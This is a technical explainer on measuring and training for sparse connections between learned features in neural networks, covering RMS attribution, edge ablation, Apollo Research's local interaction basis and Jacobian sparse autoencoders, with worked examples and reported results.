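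A plain average can hide strong interactions. Suppose that *y* = 2*a*, and that *a* is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The attributions are 2 and −2, so their average is zero, although *y* depends on nothing but *a*. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the root mean square (RMS) over a dataset of *N* inputs:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

Squaring removes the signs, so *E* is 2 in this example. It also breaks completeness, because the averaged values no longer add up to the later feature's activation. The dispute over completeness therefore matters less for interaction graphs. In transformers, some cancellation remains because an earlier feature can act from several positions in a text, and Bushnaq and colleagues add up its attributions from all of them before squaring.

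An interaction that is strong but rare gets a low score. If its attribution is 10 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its RMS is 0.1, the same as for an interaction that contributes 0.1 on every input. Its average absolute value would be even lower, at 0.001. The Apollo Research team addresses this by setting the threshold for a connection low enough that a sizeable effect on a handful of inputs still counts. But a threshold that keeps this rare interaction also keeps every constant interaction with the same RMS.

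Sparse dictionaries contain many rare interactions. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, Farnik and colleagues paired latents from before an MLP with latents from after it, and counted how often each pair had a nonzero Jacobian entry in 10,000 web documents. The median count per pair was 3 and the mean was 179, so a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the occurrences. To find strongly connected pairs, they averaged the absolute value of the entry over only the tokens where it was nonzero. This keeps zeros from lowering the average for rare pairs, but the average for a typical pair is based on only about three observations.

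Virtual weights need no averaging, but they include interference between overlapping latents. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this interference a central obstacle to moving from graphs of single examples to an account of the whole model. One remedy, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to connections between latents that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cautions that the resulting weights depend on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original ones. A graph built with TWERA, like an RMS graph, describes the model's behaviour on particular data.

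### Counting connections and adding up their strengths

To score a graph, Farnik and colleagues count the Jacobian entries whose absolute value exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.01, as a share of the *k*² pairs of latents that can be active at once. The simpler method of counting nonzero entries doesn't work, because entries between active latents are rarely exactly zero.

In their paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues relate such a threshold to the loss. If the loss is a squared error, the effect of a weak connection on it grows with the square of the connection's weight. If a change of *ε* in the loss is tolerable, any single connection with a weight below about √*ε* can therefore be ignored. For a tolerance of 0.01, that threshold is 0.1. Many connections below the threshold can still have a significant effect together.

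Another score is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries:

$$\|J\|_1 = \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The L1 norm is useful in training because it falls a little whenever any entry shrinks, while a count changes only when an entry crosses the threshold. But the L1 norm alone doesn't show whether there are many weak connections or a few strong ones. For example, four entries of 0.25 have the same L1 norm as one entry of 1 and three zeros.

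### Why the scale of a feature matters

We can rescale a feature without changing what the network computes, so the feature's units are partly arbitrary. Both the number of Jacobian entries above a threshold and their L1 norm depend on those units. Suppose a later feature has four incoming Jacobian entries: 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. All four exceed a threshold of 0.01, and their L1 norm is 0.2. If we divide the feature's activation by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the entries become 0.008, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.003. None now exceeds the threshold, and the L1 norm is 0.02, but the feature still depends on the same four inputs in the same proportions.

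With integrated gradients, rescaling the earlier feature no longer changes the attribution. If we replace *a* in the original example with *a*′ = 10*a*, the neuron computes ReLU(0.2*a*′ − *b*). The Jacobian entry falls from 2 to 0.2, but the activation rises from 1 to 10, so the attribution is still 2. Rescaling the later feature still changes its attributions, because they have to add up to its new value.

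Farnik and colleagues limit the problem by fixing the length of every latent's decoder direction at 1, so training can't shrink a latent's activation and compensate with a longer direction. They also compare several norms of the Jacobian to check whether training has made it sparser or just smaller. If all the entries shrink by the same proportion, every norm does too. If only the weak entries shrink, the L1 norm falls while norms that depend mainly on the largest entries barely change. They found a slight overall shrinkage, but most of the change was a gain in sparsity.

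Comparing norms can't detect changes in the scale of individual features. If all the entries of a two-by-two Jacobian are 1 and we multiply one later feature by 100, its two entries become 100 and the other two are tiny by comparison. The matrix then looks half empty under any of these norms, although every connection is still there. Fixing the length of the directions is therefore the more important safeguard.

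### Removing connections until performance drops

Edge ablation scores a graph by how many connections the network needs to perform well. Bushnaq and colleagues use it as their main test of the local interaction basis. To remove the connection from feature *j* to feature *i*, they run the layer with *j* set to zero and keep only the value of *i*. They then run the layer normally to get all the other later features, which *j* can still affect, and pass the combined results through the rest of the network. Removing many connections at once takes a separate run of the layer for each different set of inputs that later features lose.

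To score a layer, they rank its connections by *E*, the RMS attribution, and remove as many as possible, weakest first, while keeping the drop in performance within a set limit. The score is the number of connections that remain. They find it by binary search, which usually takes 10 to 20 trials. For a small image classifier, they allowed accuracy to fall by 0.1 percentage points. For the language model GPT-2 small, they allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large and arbitrary limit that serves only to compare sets of features. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ranking but records how the model's output changes as the number of connections varies, which avoids relying on one limit.

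Setting a feature to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches on real text, so part of the damage may come from the unusual state and not from the missing connection. Arora and colleagues mainly replace each removed activation with its average over a dataset. The two choices can give different scores for the same graph. If a feature is always close to 5, replacing it with 5 does little harm, but replacing it with 0 may do a lot.

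Edge ablation also works well only if the ranking puts the least important connections last. Suppose a layer has three connections. Removing the first raises the loss by 0.2, and removing either of the others raises it by 0.01. If the loss may rise by at most 0.1, a good ranking leaves one connection. If the ranking wrongly puts the important connection last, the first removal already exceeds the limit, and all three remain. The score is therefore an upper bound on the number of connections the network needs, and a set of features can look densely connected because the ranking is poor.

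The scale of the features matters here too. Rescaling a feature doesn't change how removing a connection affects the output, but multiplying a later feature by 10 raises *E* tenfold for all its incoming connections. Those connections move up the ranking, so more important connections to other features may be removed before them.

Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, but this result depended partly on the ranking method. They ranked individual units, not connections, and measured how few they needed to reproduce a language model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, MLP neurons appeared somewhat less sparse than SAE latents. When they ranked the same neurons and latents in the same model with RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

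## The local interaction basis, a rotation that reduces interactions

In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether choosing better axes for a trained network's activations would make its features connect sparsely. Their method, the local interaction basis (LIB), finds these axes by linear algebra instead of training a dictionary. It can find no more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. LIB had some success on two small networks but failed on language models, and its developers have since moved on to other methods.

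Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately limited the number of features. They left out superposition because they wanted to start with the simplest version of their theory and to try a different approach from other researchers.

### Building the basis from the last layer backwards

The LIB features of each layer depend on those of the next, so the calculation starts at the final layer. There it subtracts the average activation over a dataset and rotates the axes using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated.

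Each earlier layer goes through two transformations. The first begins with the same centring and rotation, then drops the directions in which the activations hardly vary and divides each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation (whitening). Dropping these directions removes activations that are fixed combinations of others, which were one source of free parameters in the theorem on degeneracy. After whitening, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and any further rotation keeps them that way. The second transformation is such a rotation, so the method can choose it based only on what the next layer does with the activations.

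To do this, it computes the Jacobian *J*(*x*) from the whitened coordinates to the finished features of the next layer, for every input *x*. It stacks these matrices into one tall matrix, with a row for each later feature on each input, and takes the right singular vectors of the stack. These are perpendicular directions ordered by their effect on the next layer. A small step along the first one changes the later features more, in root-mean-square terms, than an equal step in any other direction. Bushnaq and colleagues compute them as the eigenvectors of a smaller matrix:

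$$M_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ik}(x)$$

The method rotates the axes to these eigenvectors and drops those with eigenvalues near zero, since moving along them has no effect on the next layer. It multiplies each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, which is its singular value up to a constant factor. The whole transformation is

$$\hat{f} = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, D^{-1/2}\, U\,(f - \bar{f})$$

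where *f̄* is the average activation, *U* and *D* contain the principal directions and their variances, and *V* and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of *M*.

The last step also sets the units of each feature so that its standard deviation equals its root-mean-square effect on the next layer. The features don't depend on the layer's original coordinates. For a closely related basis, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that any invertible linear change to a layer's activations leads to the same features if the weights undo the change. The only exceptions are reversed axes and cases where two eigenvalues are equal.

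The related global interaction basis, which came first, uses derivatives of the final layer's features instead of the next layer's. The two gave similar results. In one small transformer, the global version needed 131 connections across attention and the local version needed 133, while both needed 82 across the MLP. The team preferred the local version because it takes less computation.

LIB assumes that each layer is a function of the one before, so to apply it to transformers, the team treated the residual stream as part of every layer's input and output. They also had to adjust for layer normalization, which rescales the activation vector by its own variance. Every feature affects the variance, and the variance affects every feature, so this operation would fill the graph with connections. To avoid this, the team made the variance a separate feature that LIB leaves unchanged. Each original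 feature then mostly connects to a single feature across the normalization, apart from its connections to and from the variance.

Attention also lets each token position affect later ones, which multiplies the number of derivatives. The team reduced the computation by taking derivatives of random combinations of positions. For GPT-2 small, the second transformation still took about 24 GPU-hours on 512,000 tokens.

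### Why the rotation should make connections sparser

The two-neuron layer used earlier, without its ReLU, computes *y*₁ = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. It needs only two connections if the features on both sides are the sum and the difference. LIB finds these features if the inputs are already white. The outputs then vary most along their sum and least along their difference, so PCA makes these the output features. The right singular vectors, which give the input features, are also the sum and the difference. After rescaling by the singular values, 3 and 1, each input feature equals the output feature it feeds. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that with LIB, in any network whose layers are all linear, each feature passes unchanged from layer to layer along a single connection.

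In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian at one input takes the place of the weight matrix. A matrix of rank *r* has at least *r* nonzero entries in any coordinates, and exactly *r* when written in its singular vectors, so the singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for one data point. This requires using singular vectors on both sides of the layer. But LIB chooses the later layer's features first, and in a nonlinear network those features may not line up with the singular vectors for any particular input.

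A further problem is that the Jacobian changes from input to input across a dataset. If the example includes its ReLUs again, both neurons might be on for half the inputs and only the first on for the other half. The leading singular vector is then (0.71, 0.71) for the first half and (0.89, 0.45) for the second, where orthogonal directions have no effect. Stacking the Jacobians gives (0.79, 0.62), which matches neither, so on the second half two features affect the first neuron where one would have been enough.

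Bushnaq and colleagues describe the stacked matrix as a guess at the best basis for a whole dataset, and they haven't proved that it gives the sparsest interactions in all cases. The calculation concentrates a layer's influence in as few features as possible, but it doesn't count connections, so each of those features can still affect many others.

The theory behind the method is approximate too. Bushnaq and colleagues derive the original basis using two assumptions they call strong: that one can average activations and derivatives separately, and that free directions in the network's parameters mostly stay within single layers.

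### Results on two small networks

The team compared LIB with PCA alone. This isolates the contribution of the second transformation but does not show how LIB compares with the network's own neurons.

The first test used one-layer transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research had found that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine the waves to represent the sum. A good feature, at least before the attention step, should therefore correspond to a single frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points, and all reached 100 percent accuracy.

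They then used edge ablation to find how many connections each model needed to stay above 99.9 percent. Across attention, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in all five models. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three and more in two.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. In the layer between attention and the MLP, the team checked the first 25 features of each model for ones with incoming connections but no outgoing ones, and found around 14 with PCA and 3 with LIB. But LIB's features weren't clearly better at isolating single frequencies. Among the leading features of all five models, 74 LIB features and 68 PCA features owed more than 90 percent of their variance to a single frequency, and the whole difference came from one model. In the other four, PCA was slightly ahead, by 63 to 61.

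The second test used five image classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The team trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA between every pair of layers in every model. Two layers of 60 neurons can have 3,600 connections between them, but in the model the team examined most closely, about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

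In each layer of that model, LIB also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions. When used to tell animals from vehicles, the final layer's direction scored 0.932 and the full network scored 0.946, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test this interpretation, the team set the activation along the direction for each image to the average for the image's true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell the two categories apart. But category explained only 54 percent of the variance along the direction, and the rest could be noise or a second function.

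These classifiers are an easy case. Their accuracy was between 46.6 and 48.4 percent, while a linear classifier on the pixels reaches about 41 percent. If most of what they compute is close to linear, they resemble the networks for which the theory guarantees sparse connections.

### Results on language models

In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, with either LIB or PCA. LIB did slightly better in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the differences were noisy. In their summary of the work, they report no gain in sparsity for this model.

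The graph is also hard to read even with 80 to 95 percent of its interactions removed. If two layers each had 768 features, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, each feature in the later layer would keep 38 to 154 inputs on average.

The features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. The first four were clear, but they tracked a token's position in the text rather than its meaning, and PCA found similar ones. One marked the first position, another rose steadily with position, and two rose and fell in waves across positions. Position explained about 97 percent of the variance in these four features.

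Most of the other features the team looked at had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, and most negatively to tokens such as "cos". Neither pattern explained the texts where the feature was moderately active, so an interpretation based only on the strongest examples would have seemed more accurate than it was.

The interaction graph was equally unhelpful. Positional features connected strongly to most features on the other side of attention, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The team could interpret little else in the dense connections across attention and the MLPs, and found no evidence of modules.

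LIB did somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It gave sparser interactions than PCA across every attention and MLP layer. This may be because the model is smaller, or because the team could use more data. They used 10 million tokens for the second transformation, about 20 times as many as for GPT-2 small.

They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data, because they judged that even a similar improvement wouldn't be enough. Raising the share of removable interactions from 80 to 90 percent, for example, would still leave about 77 inputs per feature in a layer of 768.

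### Was the number of features the problem?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because language models have more features than dimensions. The three features from earlier, at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, show how this would defeat the method. Suppose they are equally common, no two are ever active together, and each turns on its own ReLU neuron in the next layer. The layer then has three connections when described with the three features, but at least four when described with two coordinates, because at most two of the neurons can depend on a single coordinate each and the third has to combine both.

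LIB can't find even the best pair of coordinates here. The activations vary equally in every direction in the plane, and every direction has the same average squared effect on the next layer, so neither PCA nor the singular vectors single out any axes. Both steps rely on averages of products of two coordinates, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, they can't use the fact that the features are rarely active.

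One reader of the team's forum summary suggested another cause. When an attention head puts almost all its weight on one position, small changes barely affect that weight, so derivatives can miss an important connection. Someone replied that they doubted this was the problem, because taking derivatives along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. Their best guess was that the cause was sparse representations with more features than dimensions.

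The diagnosis is still a guess, because the team didn't test it by building a version of LIB with more features than dimensions. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, which complicates the diagnosis because neurons are also limited to one per dimension of their layer. A sparse description therefore seems possible under that limit in at least some parts of a language model.

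However, the two results concern different parts of a network. In GPT-2 small, LIB's features described the activations entering and leaving each MLP, not the neurons inside it. Both results would make sense if superposition is common in the residual stream but rare among MLP neurons, as Linsefors expects.

### What replaced it

Researchers at Apollo Research still sought a sparse graph but no longer restricted themselves to rotations. Their organization's later post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describes the features a model really uses as those that give its computation the simplest graph, with the fewest edges. It argues that one can't find these features by studying each layer's activations in isolation.

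One of the post's examples is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate *x*². Only one direction in activation space matters, the direction of the output weights, and it can't be identified from the activations alone. A commenter pointed out that a PCA of the gradients finds it, since every gradient is a multiple of that direction. LIB's second transformation uses the same information. The problem is harder when thousands of such computations share the same neurons, because the directions that matter overlap. The post suggests either penalizing connections between features in different layers while learning the features, or decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations.

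Much of the LIB team took the second route. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. They train the components so that each is as simple as possible and only a few are needed on any input. The sum requirement is meant to prevent a problem with dictionaries. If a layer performs only one linear map, a transcoder can keep splitting that map into more latents, which adds connections to describe even though the map hasn't changed. Weight components can't be added as freely because they must still sum to the original weights. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one with features in superposition, but it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on real models.

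*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so LIB's limit on the number of features no longer applies. During training, an adversary removes pieces that the network supposedly doesn't need on a given input, in whatever combination does the most damage. Under standard training, the decomposition reproduced the model better than transcoders did at the same level of sparsity.

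Sparsity here means that few pieces are needed on each input, so the method no longer directly requires few connections. The other approach keeps that requirement and also uses dictionaries. Braun and colleagues see no reason to expect sparsely active latents to connect sparsely unless they are trained to, and Farnik and colleagues added sparse connections as a goal in training sparse autoencoders.

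## Jacobian sparse autoencoders, trained to connect sparsely

Farnik and colleagues train two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output, and penalize connections between their latents. They call these Jacobian sparse autoencoders, or JSAEs. LIB could find no more features than a layer has dimensions, but each JSAE dictionary has 32 or 64 times that many latents.

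JSAEs are trained on ordinary text rather than on a chosen task, so their dictionaries describe whatever the MLP does on that text. Researchers who look for circuits often start from a task, such as choosing the right verb form, and search for the part of the network that performs it. Farnik and colleagues point out that nobody can go through every task a language model performs.

### The training objective

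Let *x* be the vector that enters the MLP *f*, and let *y* = *f*(*x*) be its output. The first autoencoder encodes *x* as latent activations and decodes them into an estimate *x̂*. The second does the same for *y*. Both use TopK, usually with *k* = 32. To relate the two sets of latents, Farnik and colleagues define the function

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

The steps run from right to left. TopK (*τ*ₖ) keeps the *k* largest input latents, the first autoencoder's decoder *d*ₓ turns them into a vector, the MLP transforms that vector, and the second autoencoder's encoder *e*ᵧ computes the output latents. The result is the MLP written as a function from input latents to output latents. If *J* is the Jacobian of this function, the loss is

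$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third is the Jacobian's L1 norm, divided by *k*² and multiplied by *λ*. At most *k*² entries can be nonzero on one token, so dividing by *k*² gives roughly the average strength of a connection between active latents. The coefficient *λ* sets the tradeoff between accurate reconstructions and weaker connections. With *λ* = 0, the two autoencoders are ordinary SAEs that learn independently. The loss needs no penalty on the number of active latents, because TopK already fixes that number. The language model's weights don't change during training.

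The penalty applies to each token separately. It reduces the number of connections on each token but doesn't encourage reuse of the same connections across tokens, so it doesn't directly optimize for a graph that is sparse over all inputs.

At first, Farnik and colleagues passed the reconstruction *x̂* through the MLP and trained the second autoencoder on the result. This made training unstable, because every change in the first autoencoder changed the second one's data, and early in training that data was meaningless. They switched to passing the true *x* through the MLP, so both autoencoders learn from the model's real activations. However, the function *f*ₛ still starts from the latents, so it describes what the MLP would do with *x̂*. Any part of *x* that the first autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also affect *y*, but the Jacobian doesn't include it.

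### From a trillion derivatives to about a thousand per token

For a model with a width of 1,000, a dictionary might have 32,000 latents. The Jacobian between two such dictionaries has about a billion entries for each token, or about a trillion for a training batch of 1,000 tokens.

Farnik and colleagues compute only the Jacobian entries for which both the input latent and the output latent are active. With *k* = 32 active latents on each side, that is 1,024 entries per token, about a millionth of the total.

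The TopK step at the start of *f*ₛ makes the other entries exactly zero. The first encoder has already reduced the latents to *k*, so applying TopK again leaves them unchanged, but it changes the derivatives. The decoder is linear, so without this step, slightly raising an inactive input latent would change the MLP's output. With it, a slight rise isn't enough to bring the latent into the top *k*, so the output stays the same. Farnik and colleagues consider a zero derivative correct here, because the autoencoder could never produce an input with more than *k* active latents. TopK in the second encoder likewise makes the derivatives of inactive output latents zero.

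These derivatives treat which latents are active as fixed, but larger changes often alter which ones are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single latents in ordinary TopK dictionaries for the residual stream, which changed the set of active latents one layer later in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

### A closed form for the active block

The MLPs in GPT-2 and Pythia have two weight matrices with an activation function between them:

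$$z = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad y = W_2\,\phi(z) + b_2$$

Let the columns of *D* be the decoder directions of the *k* active input latents, and let the rows of *E* be the encoder directions of the *k* active output latents. The earlier formula for a single Jacobian entry adds up the effects that pass through each neuron, each scaled by the slope *φ*′ of the activation function. The biases are constants, so they drop out. Written for all active pairs at once, the formula becomes a product of matrices:

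$$J_{\text{active}} = \underbrace{(E\,W_2)}_{k \times d_{\text{MLP}}}\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\;\underbrace{(W_1 D)}_{d_{\text{MLP}} \times k}$$

where *d*_MLP is the number of neurons in the MLP.

Take two active latents on each side and three ReLU neurons, with the second neuron off:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

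Each output latent depends on one input latent, and the average absolute entry is 1. If the second neuron turns on, the middle matrix becomes the identity:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both output latents now depend on both input latents, and the average rises to 2.5. The second neuron responds to both input latents and contributes to both output latents, so it creates all the extra connections. To lower the penalty, training has to find latents that share fewer neurons like this one, or whose shared neurons have effects that cancel out.

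General-purpose differentiation software would need *k* backward passes to compute this block, but the formula needs only three matrix multiplications and some fast elementwise steps. Farnik and colleagues timed ten runs of each kind on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens. A pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes on average, and one ordinary SAE took 33. Training two ordinary SAEs separately would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds only about a tenth to the training time.

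In the forum post that announced the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik says that TopK isn't essential, but that it keeps the block the same size on every token, which makes it easier to process many tokens together. The team also tried about a dozen other penalties. One of them, SCAD, stops growing once an entry is large enough, so it doesn't keep weakening strong connections. It seemed slightly better than the L1 norm, but the team used the L1 norm in the paper because it is simpler.

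### Sparser connections at a small cost in accuracy

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on three open language models, the Pythia models with about 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained each pair of autoencoders on 300 million tokens. In all three models, JSAEs had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs. Their main example is layer 15 of Pythia-410m, where they measured the entries over 10 million tokens.

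The remaining connection strength is concentrated in a few pairs of latents. In Pythia-410m, the median pair's Jacobian entry had an average absolute value of 0.0007 on the tokens where it was nonzero. Individual entries reached 0.23 to 0.40 in the five strongly connected pairs that Farnik and colleagues describe in detail.

The median was higher in the smaller models, at 0.0045 in Pythia-160m and 0.0087 in Pythia-70m. The paper's usual threshold of 0.01 is therefore just above the median in the smallest model and about 15 times the median in the largest. It can show that JSAEs have sparser connections than ordinary SAEs in the same layer, but not which model has the sparsest connections.

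To see whether training for a sparse Jacobian made the autoencoders worse, Farnik and colleagues measured how accurately they rebuilt the activations, and how much worse the model predicted text when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. With a small *λ*, JSAEs performed about as well as ordinary SAEs. Above *λ* = 1, every measure of quality got worse. At intermediate values, the Jacobian was much sparser and the model's predictions were only slightly worse. Farnik and colleagues judged the best value to be about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for Pythia-70m.

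These values came from one layer in each model. When the team used *λ* = 1 at every layer, reconstruction was generally poorer in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. They suspect each layer needs its own settings.

Almost all the loss of quality occurred in the output autoencoder, and Farnik and colleagues left the reason for later work. One possible reason is that the closed form contains the output autoencoder's encoder, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking the encoder directions, which also makes the output latents too small to rebuild *y*. The closed form also contains the input autoencoder's decoder, but training can only turn the decoder directions, not shrink them, because each has a fixed length of 1.

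### Do the latents and their connections make sense?

In an automated test, JSAE latents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary SAE latents. A language model explains a latent based on the texts that activate it most, and a language model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activate the latent. The two kinds of autoencoder had very similar scores at every layer of Pythia-70m and every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m.

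This result shows that the penalty did little harm to individual latents, but it is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Farnik and colleagues cite a finding that ordinary SAEs score about as well on randomly initialized transformers as on trained ones. The test also scores each latent separately, so it doesn't show whether the connections make sense.

To examine the connections, the team looked at the pairs of latents with the strongest average connections. Besides the pair for tokens such as "didn", they describe four others in Pythia-410m:

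| Input latent is active on | Output latent is active on | Largest Jacobian entry |
|---|---|---|
| "there" (weakly), and "may" or "would" after "there" (strongly) | both of these | 0.33 |
| parts of German names (weakly) | parts of German names (weakly) | 0.28 |
| the prefix "non-" | the prefix "non-" | 0.25 |
| words and contexts to do with food service | words and contexts to do with food service | 0.23 |

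In four of the five pairs, including the one for "didn", the two latents respond to the same thing. These connections are easy to understand but reveal little computation, because the MLP receives a feature and writes a similar one. A more informative example would show the MLP combining two or three different features into a new one, but the paper has no clear case of this.

A large Jacobian entry also doesn't mean that the input latent accounts for much of the output latent's activation. In one text containing "there was nothing else", the entry for the first pair in the table peaked at 0.335 and the input latent peaked at 0.57. By this measure, the input latent contributed at most their product, 0.19, at any token. The output latent peaked at 4.7, so nearly all of its activation came from elsewhere.

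Farnik and colleagues expected the activations of connected latents to correlate with the Jacobian entry between them. In a small sample from Pythia-70m, most correlations were only about 0.1. They concluded that the pairs were generally interpretable, but that interpreting them properly is a subtle problem that needs more work.

One commenter on the forum post said the paper would be much more compelling if it showed a clear improvement on some measure of interpretability or gave a compelling example. Farnik agreed and said the team had lacked the engineering time.

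### How JSAEs differ from transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with sparse latents but leaves the input and output vectors dense. JSAEs keep the original neurons and use sparse latents to represent the input and output vectors.

Suppose an MLP combines a feature for negation with a feature for the past tense to produce a feature that predicts "didn't". A transcoder might have a latent that activates when both are present, which would show that the MLP does something with negated past tense. JSAEs might have a latent for each of the three features, with two strong Jacobian entries showing which inputs the MLP used to produce the output.

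A transcoder only imitates the MLP, so its errors can misrepresent the computation. JSAEs describe the original MLP, but each Jacobian entry adds up the effects of thousands of neurons and can change from token to token. Transcoders have an advantage for tracing a computation across layers. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* points out that the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear when attention patterns are held fixed.

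Farnik and colleagues say they know of no meaningful way to compare the two methods numerically without much more work on how to evaluate descriptions of MLPs. A forum commenter replied that both methods address the same problem of finding interpretable circuits, and asked to see how the circuits differ. The commenter also suggested a simple baseline that matches each feature in the MLP's input to the most similar feature in its output. This might find many of the published pairs, since most of them connect latents that represent the same thing. To show that the Jacobian penalty is useful, researchers would need to find meaningful connections that such matching misses.

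### Does the method make the model sparse, or only its description?

Another commenter wrote that the goal should be to make the language model's own computation sparse, but that the method seems to do this only for the autoencoders. The commenter asked why not remove some of the model's weights instead.

The commenter is right that training doesn't change the model. It adjusts *E* and *D* in the closed form and leaves *W*₁ and *W*₂ fixed. A non-technical summary by Farnik and colleagues could mislead readers, because it says the method encourages most of the hidden connections "to fade out". The connections that fade are between latents.

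A sparser description can still be informative about the model. A sparse Jacobian on one token would prove little, because a change of features can make any single layer look sparse. But JSAEs must use the same dictionaries for every token, with only 32 latents active on each side, and still reconstruct *x* and *y* accurately. A given MLP may not allow this with few strong connections.

Farnik makes a similar argument in the post, describing the work as a test of a hypothesis. If interpretability requires sparse computation, researchers need to know whether language models contain any. Farnik concludes that they do, at least in their MLPs. The strength of this conclusion depends on how much sparsity the same autoencoder training can produce in a randomly initialized model. In the team's comparison, such models had much denser Jacobians than trained ones.

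*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short forum post, includes JSAEs among the attempts to make connections between features sparse, but recommends weight sparsity as a very straightforward way to ensure this. If most weights are zero, most neurons can't interact directly. The drawback is that making weights sparse produces a different model, while JSAEs can describe one that people already use.

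### Limits and extensions

JSAEs cover one MLP at a time and leave out attention, so they can't trace a computation through a whole model or from one token to another. The published code also doesn't handle gated MLPs, which most recent language models use. A gated MLP multiplies two sets of neuron values together:

$$y = W_2\big(\phi(g) \odot u\big), \qquad g = W_g x, \qquad u = W_u x$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy, and the product rule does give a similar closed form:

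$$J_{\text{active}} = E\,W_2\Big[\text{diag}\big(\phi'(g)\odot u\big)\,W_g + \text{diag}\big(\phi(g)\big)\,W_u\Big]D$$

It is less certain that the connections would be as sparse. One forum commenter cited evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs and suggested that gating's extra flexibility might prevent both methods from finding sparse connections.

Fillingham and colleagues independently trained JSAEs on a small transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters. They tried twelve values of *λ* at each layer, and the best value varied almost threefold between layers, which supports Farnik and colleagues' suspicion that each layer needs its own. Even with the best value for each layer, JSAEs beat ordinary TopK SAEs at only two of the four layers on Fillingham and colleagues' benchmark, which also takes reconstruction into account. At the first layer, even the smallest penalty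 they tried made the score much worse, so the best value there may have been smaller still.

They also extended the closed form to the whole MLP step of a transformer, which includes the normalization before the MLP and the addition of its output to the residual stream:

$$J_{\text{active}} = E\,\big(I + W_2\,\text{diag}(\phi'(z))\,W_1\,\text{diag}(h'(\hat{x}))\big)\,D$$

The identity matrix *I* represents the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. It contributes *ED*, the matrix of virtual weights between the active latents. The function *h* is the normalization. Standard layer normalization makes every output depend on every input, and Fillingham and colleagues considered its Jacobian too large to compute during training. They replaced it with DynamicTanh, which acts on each number separately, and fine-tuned the model to work with the change. However, they report JSAE results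 only for the MLP, so it is unclear how well the penalty works on the whole step.

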